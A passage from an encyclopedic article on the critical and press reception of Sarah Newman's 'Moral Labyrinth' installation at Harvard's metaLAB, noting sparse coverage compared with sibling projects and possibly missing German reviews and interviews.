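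The Rockefeller Foundation, which hosted Newman for a residency at its Bellagio Center in 2019, has also praised the work. Its *Bellagio Dialogues* page introducing a video of her describes the labyrinth as "challenging a wide range of societal structures", but doesn't name any. Her biography lists an Ars Electronica Award for Digital Humanity without naming the winning work, so the award can't be taken as recognition of the labyrinth.

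### The press record

The press list in metaLAB's catalogue has only one article on the labyrinth, the Gazette's report from Linz, which also covers two other metaLAB projects. The Gazette is Harvard's official newspaper, so the university was reporting on itself. But the list leaves out Cannon and McDougall's article, which the *Crimson* published about three months before metaLAB finished the catalogue.

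Other metaLAB works drew much more attention than *Moral Labyrinth*. *Wired* covered Albrecht's *Artificial Senses*, which turns the sensor data of phones and laptops into images. The *Boston Globe* wrote about *The Laughing Room*, an imitation sitcom set where an algorithm plays canned laughter when it classifies something a visitor says as funny. The technology magazine *Engadget* wrote about Newman's own *The Future of Secrets*, so the difference in attention was not simply because reporters hadn't heard of her.

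The labyrinth may just have been harder to report on. *Artificial Senses* gave editors striking pictures, and the *Globe*'s headline on *The Laughing Room* led with the book one of its creators had written with Lin-Manuel Miranda. A floor covered in questions photographs less well, and most of a visitor's experience of it is internal.

No independent review in English is known. One in German may exist, because the German press covered related work. In January 2018, the month the panels went up at Rainbow Unicorn, the *Berliner Zeitung*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the theatre site *nachtkritik.de* covered *The Hairs of Your Head Are Numbered*, a performance about body data that Albrecht worked on. metaLAB listed all three articles but nothing from the German or Austrian press about *Moral Labyrinth*.

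A longer interview with Newman also seems to be missing. The Berkman Klein Center's site has a short excerpt, apparently from an interview for MozFest, in which she discusses Socratic dialogue and the single path to the centre. The full interview has not been found, and it may have included her comments on how people in London reacted.
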